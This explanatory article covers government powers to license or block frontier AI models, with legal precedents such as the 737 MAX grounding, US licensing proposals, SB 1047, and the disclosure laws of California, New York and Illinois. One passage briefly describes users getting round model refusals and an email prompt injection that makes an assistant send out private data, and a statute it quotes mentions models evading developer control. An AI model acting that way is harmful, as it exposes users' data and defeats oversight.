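# Government authority to license or block frontier AI deployments

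## What it means to license or block an AI model

The authority to license or block frontier AI is a government's legal power to decide whether a company may release one of the most capable AI models, and to restrict or withdraw one already in use. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and no US statute requires them to get permission before a release. Whether a statute should require it became a practical question in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. By December, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would give the government this kind of power outright.

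Most precedents come from older fields. Governments approve drugs, certify aircraft and shut down dangerous factories under statutes that differ a good deal in how much officials may do and how fast.

### Models, deployment and open weights

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), the policy analyst Gregory Smith divides developing and using a model into three stages. First, a developer secures a computing cluster of thousands of specialised chips, either its own or a cloud company's. It then trains the model on the cluster, starting with random weights and adjusting them as the model processes enormous quantities of data. The final stage is deployment, when people use the model.

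A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A statute needs a more precise definition, so drafters usually use the amount of computing used in training, the developer's size, or what the model can do in tests. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

External deployment means making a model available to outside users through a website, an app or an interface that other companies' software can use. Internal deployment means using it inside the company that built it, for instance to write code or run experiments. Even a strict law on releases may leave a company free to use an unreleased model internally for as long as it likes.

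Some developers publish a model's weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. A government that wants to keep an open-weight model out of circulation therefore has to act before the weights are published.

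Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a model's weights, even if the weights never left the company. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez gives the example of Everalbum, a photo app maker that trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete the model, but the order relied on the company's own sworn statement to confirm the deletion.

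The debate often concerns two legal instruments, licences and blocking orders. A licence is permission that the law requires a developer to hold before training, releasing or operating a model. A blocking order is a government or court order that forbids a model's release, or restricts or withdraws a model already released. A country can have either instrument without the other, though both are used in aviation.

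### From disclosure to licensing

The weakest rules only require developers to disclose information. A disclosure law might require a developer to publish its plan for handling dangerous capabilities or to report serious incidents to an agency, and penalize it for failing to do so or for lying. The developer could still release any model it liked. According to Perez, American state AI statutes go about this far, imposing duties to report, assess or disclose but giving nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

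A testing requirement makes the developer give its model to a government laboratory or an independent evaluator, which checks, for example, whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Officials then do not have to rely on the developer's word. But they cannot act on the results unless another law lets them, so the developer may release the model even if the tests find dangerous capabilities.

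In workplace safety law, for example, officials can stop an imminent danger only through a judge. If an inspector finds a trench about to collapse on the people digging it, the U.S. Code (2017) requires the inspector to warn the workers and the employer, and to tell them that a recommendation is going to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary may then petition a federal district court, which can order people out. The danger must be one that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. An order issued without notice to the employer lapses within five days.

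Congress also guarded against inaction. If the Secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" declines to go to court, workers who may be harmed as a result can sue to compel the Secretary to do so.

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act grants a stronger power. Under the current U.S. Code, it applies when the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives evidence that a source of pollution presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. Here too, the agency normally sues, but if a suit could not protect the public promptly, it may issue its own order, which takes effect at once. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that its information is accurate. The order lasts up to 60 days. If the agency sues within that time, the order runs for another 14 days or for as long as the court allows. Until 1990 the initial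 limit was 24 hours. EPA's *Guidance on Section 303 of the Clean Air Act* (1999) describes the section as a "gap-filling" authority for dangers that the rest of the statute does not cover.

Some regulators can act without a court. When the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an emergency affecting air safety, the agency can issue an order that binds everyone immediately and has no fixed end. Perez points out that European law on major industrial hazards requires, rather than allows, member states to prohibit the operation of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

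A licensing requirement prohibits an otherwise legal activity until the government approves it. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and the company has to supply the evidence, chiefly from clinical trials, that the drug is safe and works. If the agency remains unconvinced, the drug stays off the market, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous.

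Aircraft also need a licence. Daniel Elwell (2019), then the FAA's acting head, described the process to a House subcommittee in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The manufacturer applies for approval of its design, the FAA decides which safety standards apply, and they agree on the analysis, inspections and flight tests required. The manufacturer must show that the design complies, and the FAA decides whether it has. Manufacturers' staff do some of the checking on the FAA's behalf. In 2019, 79 organisations, including Boeing, had the authority to do this. Elwell insisted that this "is not self-certification", because the FAA supervises the work and keeps the key decisions.

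These powers differ in who must persuade whom, and in what happens in the meantime. If officials must petition a court, the dangerous activity can continue until they convince a judge. A direct order stops the activity first and leaves the company to challenge it afterwards. Under licensing, the activity cannot begin until the company convinces the regulator, so delay harms the company rather than the public. For AI, licensing is the most protective of the three and also the easiest to abuse, because an agency can block a release by failing to answer.

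A government can require licences before a model is released. In Smith's hypothetical example, Microsoft holds a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI holds one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. He argues that licensing only deployment would miss some of the danger, because a rival state could steal a powerful model from a poorly secured cluster before its developer applied to release it.

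### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA regulated the Boeing 737 MAX both before and after it entered service. Boeing applied for approval in June 2012, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 after 297 test flights, according to Elwell. On 29 October 2018, a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea about thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that tilts the nose up or down, began to move by itself. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a software change.

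On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died.

China's regulator grounded the plane on Monday 11 March. That day the FAA sent other regulators a list of the steps it had already taken, and received more tracking data on the flight. The European Union's regulator, EASA, followed China on Tuesday, when its *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) took effect at 19:00 UTC. By then more than 40 countries had taken the plane out of service, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Yet Elwell said that evening that the FAA's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and that no foreign regulator had sent data that would justify doing so.

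Some of his own staff disagreed. An FAA engineer drafted a preliminary analysis that Tuesday that put the risk to the MAX fleet at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to Shepardson's Reuters report on a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Wallace, covering the same review for CNN, reported that engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing recommended grounding the planes because the two crashes looked alike. Their superiors chose to wait for more detailed data. They had some reason to, since other evidence suggested that different systems caused the crashes.

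Better data came on Wednesday 13 March. According to the FAA (2020), wreckage from the site showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down automatically. Satellite tracking of the flight, compared with data from Lion Air's flight recorder, pointed to a possible link between the crashes. The agency grounded the fleet that day, and President Trump announced the decision himself, as Reints (2019) reported in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*. China, the European Union and Canada had all acted earlier (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

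Regulators around the world had roughly the same facts on Tuesday. Some grounded the MAX because two crashes of a new aircraft looked alike, while the FAA wanted evidence that they shared a cause. No MAX crashed during the extra day or two, but the FAA could not have known that in advance, and its own engineer's estimate was a reason not to wait.

The order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), is about two pages long. It barred US airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory. The FAA gave as its reason only that "some similarities" between the accidents justified looking into "the possibility of a shared cause". Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repair and testing, so Boeing could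 work on a remedy. A pilot who broke the order could be fined up to $1,466 per flight or lose their licence, and an airline could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review the order.

Returning the aircraft to service took much more proof. The FAA identified seven safety issues, and the central one was that the MCAS software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. A false reading could make the software push the nose down, and if the pilot corrected it with the electric trim switch, the software could push again five seconds after the pilot let go. The FAA had certified the aircraft with this design. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors, ignored them if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees, acted only once per event, and never pushed so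 far that the pilot couldn't pull the nose up. Boeing also wrote or revised eight emergency procedures and rerouted some wiring.

The FAA then had to satisfy itself that the changes worked. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the stages:

- Airline crews from four carriers took part in workload tests in December 2019.
- FAA and Boeing pilots flew the certification tests in the week of 29 June 2020.
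- The FAA published the required design changes in draft and took public comments until 21 September.
- Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union joined the FAA in evaluating new pilot training, and finished on 22 September.
- A panel of experts who had played no part in the original certification, some of them from NASA and the Air Force, delivered its final report on 17 November, and the FAA approved the new design the same day.

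On 18 November 2020, twenty months after the grounding, the FAA lifted its order in a notice with the same title, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). It had by then found that the accidents did have a common cause. But it said that day, in a statement collected in FAA (2021), "These actions do not allow the MAX to return immediately to the skies." Airlines first had to modify each existing aircraft, carry out maintenance on planes that had stood idle and get the FAA's approval for their training programmes. They also had to test the sensors and make a trial flight with every plane (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*). The FAA's own inspectors would examine each new aircraft built since the grounding.

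Ethiopia's investigators had still not finished their report. Perez stresses that the FAA had made the aircraft's return depend on proof that the danger was gone, not on a calendar date or the end of the accident inquiry. He finds no equivalent process of repair and return in AI governance.

### The choices in any AI scheme

A law on AI must first define whom it covers. With a threshold in FLOP, a developer knows before training begins whether the law applies, but the threshold becomes outdated as improved methods produce the same capability with less computing. A threshold based on tested capability tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the law covers it. Drafters must also decide how to treat internal deployment, open weights, and close relatives of a dangerous model. After two 737-8s crashed, the FAA grounded the 737-9 as well because the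 designs were nearly identical. Similarly, AI companies often sell several versions of one underlying model, and outsiders make altered copies of open ones.

A power to license or block AI models also needs a trigger for official action. In March 2019, aviation regulators had evidence from two crashes that had killed 346 people. Supporters of an AI power base their case on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of mass death, mass injury or very large damage, and they want officials to act before such harm occurs. Officials would then depend on test results, signs of trouble inside a company, or smaller incidents. Smith warned in early 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was "very much in its infancy" and that developers were discovering new abilities and safety problems after release. A law that relied only on testing before release would therefore miss some dangers, which is a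 reason to pair any licence with a power to reconsider it later.

Choosing who should decide is awkward because most of the expertise is in the companies. Smith considers the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls and AI testing; the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and guards nuclear secrets; and a new, dedicated agency. An agency short of specialists could delegate checks to developers' own staff, as the FAA does, but it would then depend on the people it regulates. A statute can also specify which officials have final authority. In the MAX case, engineers recommended one course, senior officials took another, and the president announced the eventual decision.

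Laws differ on how sure that person must be. The workplace and clean-air statutes both require an imminent danger, which is hard to show for a model whose worst uses may be months away. The FAA's test was far looser, since the agency could ground a fleet over the possibility of a common cause. A low standard makes sense when a mistaken halt would do little harm and a missed danger would kill people, but halts are usually expensive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout of 2010, the Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

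In the drilling case, a district court blocked the suspension, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An AI order that stopped every model above some FLOP threshold after one of them had caused harm would invite the same objection. But the department then withdrew its order and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not defy the injunction, which covered only the first order. Legislators who want judicial review to be effective need to consider repeat orders, how quickly a court must rule, and whether the halt stays in place until it does. They might also let people at risk challenge a refusal to act, as workplace law does.

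Last, the law has to specify how a blocked model can return to use. An order can expire, as the EPA's does after 60 days, or last until officials are satisfied, as the FAA's did. Expiry protects a company from an agency that never decides, but it also puts a dangerous product back in use if the agency is slow. The conditions for return should depend on the fault. After a panel blew out of a 737-9 on 5 January 2024, the FAA (2024) approved an inspection and maintenance routine within three weeks that would let each of the 171 grounded aircraft fly again. An AI model might need only a new safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or it might need retraining, which takes longer. Few models stay at the frontier for the twenty months that the MAX's process took, so a process that long would be close to a permanent ban for an AI developer.

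Regulators sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the product in use and restricting what it does. Perez notes that when the US road-safety agency recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their automatic steering, the company added new warnings and limits through a software update without taking any cars off the road.

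## The first licensing proposals, 2023 and 2024

### Altman's testimony and the Senate framework

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put licensing on the political agenda on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee six months after his company released ChatGPT. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do about AI, Altman said he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Under his proposal, the agency would also be able to revoke licences.

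Altman was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration is much weaker than licensing, since the government only learns that a model exists.

Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had already told senators in April, before Altman asked for one, that "we need a licensing regime", in testimony quoted by *Certified Safe* (2024), a later and much more detailed proposal. But Altman ran the best-known AI company in the world, and senators of both parties liked the idea. The law firm Pillsbury listed Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham among those who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

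Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, favored Congress regulating specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", according to SecurityWeek. Under her approach, a bank that used a model to judge loan applications would have to follow rules, but nobody would need permission to release the model.

In September the subcommittee's chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework. Licensing was the first of its five parts. Under the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body and would get a licence only if they had programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants. The requirement covered general-purpose models such as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and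 models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so it reached well beyond the frontier. The framework set no compute threshold and no test for refusing a licence. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, as Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, but Congress passed no such law.

In April 2024, a second bipartisan group, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, proposed a narrower framework. They wanted federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of only the largest models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

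### Three arguments for acting before release

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, made the fullest early case for licensing. Its 24 contributors included academics, lawyers and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed everything in it. The paper argued that frontier models pose three problems that ordinary product rules handle badly.

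One problem for regulators is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power and data, but not when the model will acquire a particular skill. Language models had improved abruptly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, although some researchers disputed that the jumps were real. Models also gained abilities after release. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and others connected models to calculators and search engines. If a developer doesn't know what its model can do, rules for hospitals or power plants may not cover the place where the harm occurs. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that the law should require thorough testing before deployment.

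The same evidence shows the limits of such testing, since users often made the discoveries. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Altman had also told the Senate that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse and learned from releasing models gradually. The paper accepts these limits and recommends that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and remain able to withdraw a model at short notice.

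A deployed model is also hard to keep safe. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users had repeatedly found wording that got around the refusals. An attacker could also hide instructions in an email that made an AI assistant reading it send out its owner's private data. Safeguards have to cover abilities the developer has not yet discovered, and they often cannot separate good uses from bad, because a company's copywriting and a propagandist's may look identical. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted whether a model was released at all to depend on its assessed risk. A model with no sign of severe risk could be released freely. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps twelve months. A model with both safe and dangerous uses would need strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. If no safeguard was good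 enough, the developer should withhold the model and consider deleting it.

The last problem is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Other groups can also build their own version of a model. Researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, in about two years. A thief can also take a model before its developer releases it.

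This is the best of the three arguments for acting early, because it concerns a mistake that no later order can undo. But it applies fully only to open or stolen weights, and a licence to deploy does nothing to prevent theft during training.

Anderljung and colleagues considered two licences. A developer would get a deployment licence by showing that it met safety standards. A development licence would come earlier, and might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. They pointed out that the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and makes laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens register and accept inspections.

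The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" did not call for licensing to begin immediately. Existing models did not appear to have the dangerous abilities it warned about, and it argued that licensing them might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. It said the government first needed safety standards, reliable tests and expert staff. It tentatively suggested exempting models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that no existing model was thought to have reached.

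### Certified Safe

*Certified Safe* proposes a specific procedure for licensing, modeled on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. A "Federal AI Administration" would have to approve each step before a developer could take the next.

In the first stage, ideation, the developer informally discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much compute it intends to use. Projects continue past this stage only if they exceed 10^26 FLOP, which no existing model had yet done, though there is some flexibility for smaller models with unusual designs.

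Before training, the developer applies for a training authorization. The application must describe the model, its data and the training schedule, show that the developer's data centres are secure enough for a model of that value, and predict how well the model will perform at several points during training. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the predictions, since these determine how much security the developer needs. The developer pays for unnecessary security if its predictions are too high, and may have to stop training partway through if they are too low.

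During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model against its predictions. If a model matches the world's best a third of the way through training and looks likely to improve a lot more, the board can order a pause. Meanwhile, the developer and the board write down what the finished model must satisfy and which experiments would prove it. Aviation rules can be very exact. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing. The FAA also adds conditions for novel designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* argues that AI requirements should be just as testable, but warns that a list of precise tests may omit something important and still look reassuring. It suggests starting with broader principles while regulators learn.

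The fourth stage is the examination. The developer runs the experiments, trying to draw out the model's worst behaviour, and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. Agency staff get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the developer which. If the model falls short, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to deploy it in a more restricted way. A successful developer receives a document listing the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal, even within the company.

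After deployment, the developer and the agency keep testing the model as people find new ways to increase its abilities, and the agency can order a recall.

*Certified Safe* supports this design by citing the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the two crashes of the 737 MAX, whose design the FAA had certified, because they happened abroad. The aviation process is still a good template, but it depends on knowing what to test for, which is much harder with AI. *Certified Safe* lists this as one of its main unsolved problems, along with the risk that a developer secretly uses an uncertified model internally.

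### Early objections and replies

Critics of licensing objected that regulators knew too little, which was hard to deny. *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warned that licensing might be "technically or institutionally infeasible". Licensing would need a dedicated agency, rules about who had to apply, and standards for testing models before release, all of which would take months or years to create.

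The brief accompanied a law review article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They examined licensing and three milder alternatives (mandatory disclosure, registration and auditing), and argued that all four could suffer from a "regulatory alignment problem", in which a rule fails to reduce the risk that prompted it or causes new harm. They recommended that the government choose measures with these limits in mind, and did not conclude that it should do nothing.

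Supporters of licensing mostly agreed that the government lacked expertise and proposed ways to build it. Smith wanted the agency to have its own machine-learning and security specialists, enough computing power to run experiments, and the freedom to react quickly. Outside contractors could help at first. *Certified Safe* added that so few models would cross a high threshold that a modest staff could examine each one closely. These proposals explained how the agency could gain expertise, but they did not show that good enough tests would exist when it opened.

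Critics also feared that licences would protect the companies that already had them. Altman's call for licensing added to this concern because he led one of those companies. Stanford HAI thought licensing could burden developers with less money the most and concentrate the market in a few firms. Smith saw the same danger in excessively complex rules. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller applicants and action against abuses of market power. They also argued that a compute threshold would itself spare small firms, since any developer using that much computing could afford the paperwork.

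That last reply weakens as methods improve. The best model of 2021, DeepMind's Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion, from the French company Mistral, outperformed it on a common test of knowledge. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold over time to compensate, but the law would then start to cover the smaller companies it was meant to spare.

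Open research raised a similar conflict. Academics can study a model much more thoroughly if they can download it, and the Stanford brief warned that licensing could impede useful safety research. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open models were a public good and wanted to exempt most of them. They compared delaying the release of the most dangerous ones to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. But they also noticed that a developer could publish a model just below the threshold, and someone else could train it further until it crossed. They suggested minimal rules for open models trained with as little as a hundredth of the threshold, which would bring many more research models under the law.

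IBM's objection that the law should govern uses of AI got the most direct answer. Such rules work where the user is a known, regulated business, such as a bank or hospital, but they do not bind a terrorist. The paper mainly addressed the risks from users who are not regulated businesses.

### What existing law could already do

With no new statute expected, Bullock, Van Arsdale and three colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI (2024) looked for existing powers that the US government could use to track and license AI hardware, the creation of models, and their dissemination. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, they identified many partial powers, but their short answer to whether the executive branch could assemble a complete licensing system from them was "no". They also thought that in most cases the executive branch should not create such a system without Congress.

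| Existing power | What it allows | Where it might help | Likelihood of use, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demanding information from companies; approving voluntary industry agreements | Hardware, creation, dissemination | Already in use; more use reasonably likely |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Giving some contracts priority and allocating resources for national defence | Hardware, creation, dissemination | Reasonably likely |
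| Export Administration Regulations | Requiring licences for some exports, including software and data | Hardware, creation, dissemination | Already in use; more use likely |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Economic sanctions in a declared emergency | Hardware, creation, dissemination | Already in use; more use possible |
| Conditions on federal funding | Setting rules for companies that take federal contracts, and perhaps grants | Hardware, creation, dissemination | Reasonably likely |
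| Federal Trade Commission powers | Acting against unfair or deceptive practices; studying industries | Creation, dissemination | Possible for tracking; unlikely for licensing |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizing or shutting down electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including servers | Creation, dissemination | Unlikely |
| Review of foreign investments | Recommending that the government cancel or unwind certain deals | Hardware, creation | Unlikely to be used directly |
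| Atomic Energy Act | Prohibiting disclosure of restricted data on nuclear weapons | Creation, dissemination | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |

Each power covers only the problem that Congress wrote it to address. Funding conditions bind only companies that want the money. The Atomic Energy Act might cover a model that reveals how to build a nuclear weapon, but not one that helps someone make a virus. Bullock and colleagues also considered the laws against biological and chemical weapons, but thought the government was unlikely to use them for this purpose.

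President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Republican officials and some industry groups objected that the act was for increasing production, not restricting it, an argument Bullock and colleagues found weak. Even so, companies only had to report and did not need permission. Export controls did involve licences, and the government used them against a released model in June 2026.

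### California's SB 1047

California came closer to enacting a law than Congress did. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to developers that did business in California, wherever they were based, and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of those models if someone had spent more than $10 million training them further.

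A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training and be able to shut the model down. Open-source developers protested that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers, and Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risk of "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. The term covered weapons of mass destruction. It also covered cyberattacks on infrastructure and crimes by autonomous AI, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

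The bill did not require a licence or any official's approval to release a model. It prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but left that judgement to the developer. If the state's attorney general disagreed, he would have had to ask a court to stop the developer, as under workplace safety law. The court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later ones. In August, Wiener had also dropped a proposed state office for frontier models after advice from industry.

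The bill divided the field even in this form. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI also opposed it, fifteen months after its chief executive had asked for a federal agency with the power to refuse licences.

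The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He said smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

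Newsom was right that the threshold was weak, and supporters of licensing had said so themselves. But his reasons do not all support the same policy. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better law would cover more developers, which many of the bill's opponents feared. Judging models by the setting in which people use them, as IBM had proposed, would do little about models whose weights anyone can download.

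The legislature did not override the veto. Newsom promised to work on new rules with outside experts, and named the institutions led by Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had opposed the bill. Cuéllar is a former state supreme court justice and one of Guha's co-authors.

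## Disclosure laws in the United States and stronger powers in Europe and China, 2025 to 2026

### Why American states chose disclosure

The expert group that Newsom had promised published its final report in June 2025, which strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. Within weeks, Scott Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. He called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

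New York and Michigan had similar bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that all three had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

Anthropic argued for this approach on its merits in July 2025, in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It said that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would soon require the wrong tests, and that agreeing on good standards might take years. Meanwhile, it argued, a law could make the largest developers publish how they manage severe risks, and legislators could use that information to decide whether stricter rules were needed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 similarly, as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. By 2026, Anthropic was asking for a government power to block releases.

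The argument addresses the strongest early objection to licensing, which was that nobody knew what tests a model should have to pass. But it holds only if companies report candidly and nothing terrible happens while the evidence accumulates.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposed even less state involvement. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that chose to join. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Private bodies could hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a government agency can. Developers might pick the most lenient certifier, so Ball proposed letting the government withdraw a careless body's authorisation. His scheme would not constrain a developer that stayed out and accepted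 the risk of being sued.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

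A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles these risks. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). This requirement is unusual because most proposals for regulating AI cover models only once a company releases them. The summaries are confidential, and the office has little power to act on them. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

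New York's law is now almost the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026. The act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

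The negotiations weakened the act. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). They also removed SB 1047's central rule, which Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes as prohibiting a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An audit requirement was also dropped after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California's legislators had also dropped a plan for annual audits from 2030 before passing SB 53.

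Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source work.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Employees who raise concerns anonymously inside the company must get monthly updates, and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's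 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. The auditor can catch a company that promised to test whether its models could help with bioweapons and never did, but a developer that promised little would easily pass the audit.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
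| Main duties of large developers | Publish a risk framework and transparency reports; summarise risks from internal use | Publish the same framework and reports; file a disclosure statement | Publish a framework and reports; file a disclosure statement; undergo annual audits |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
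| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million per violation |
| Can an official block a release? | No | No | No |

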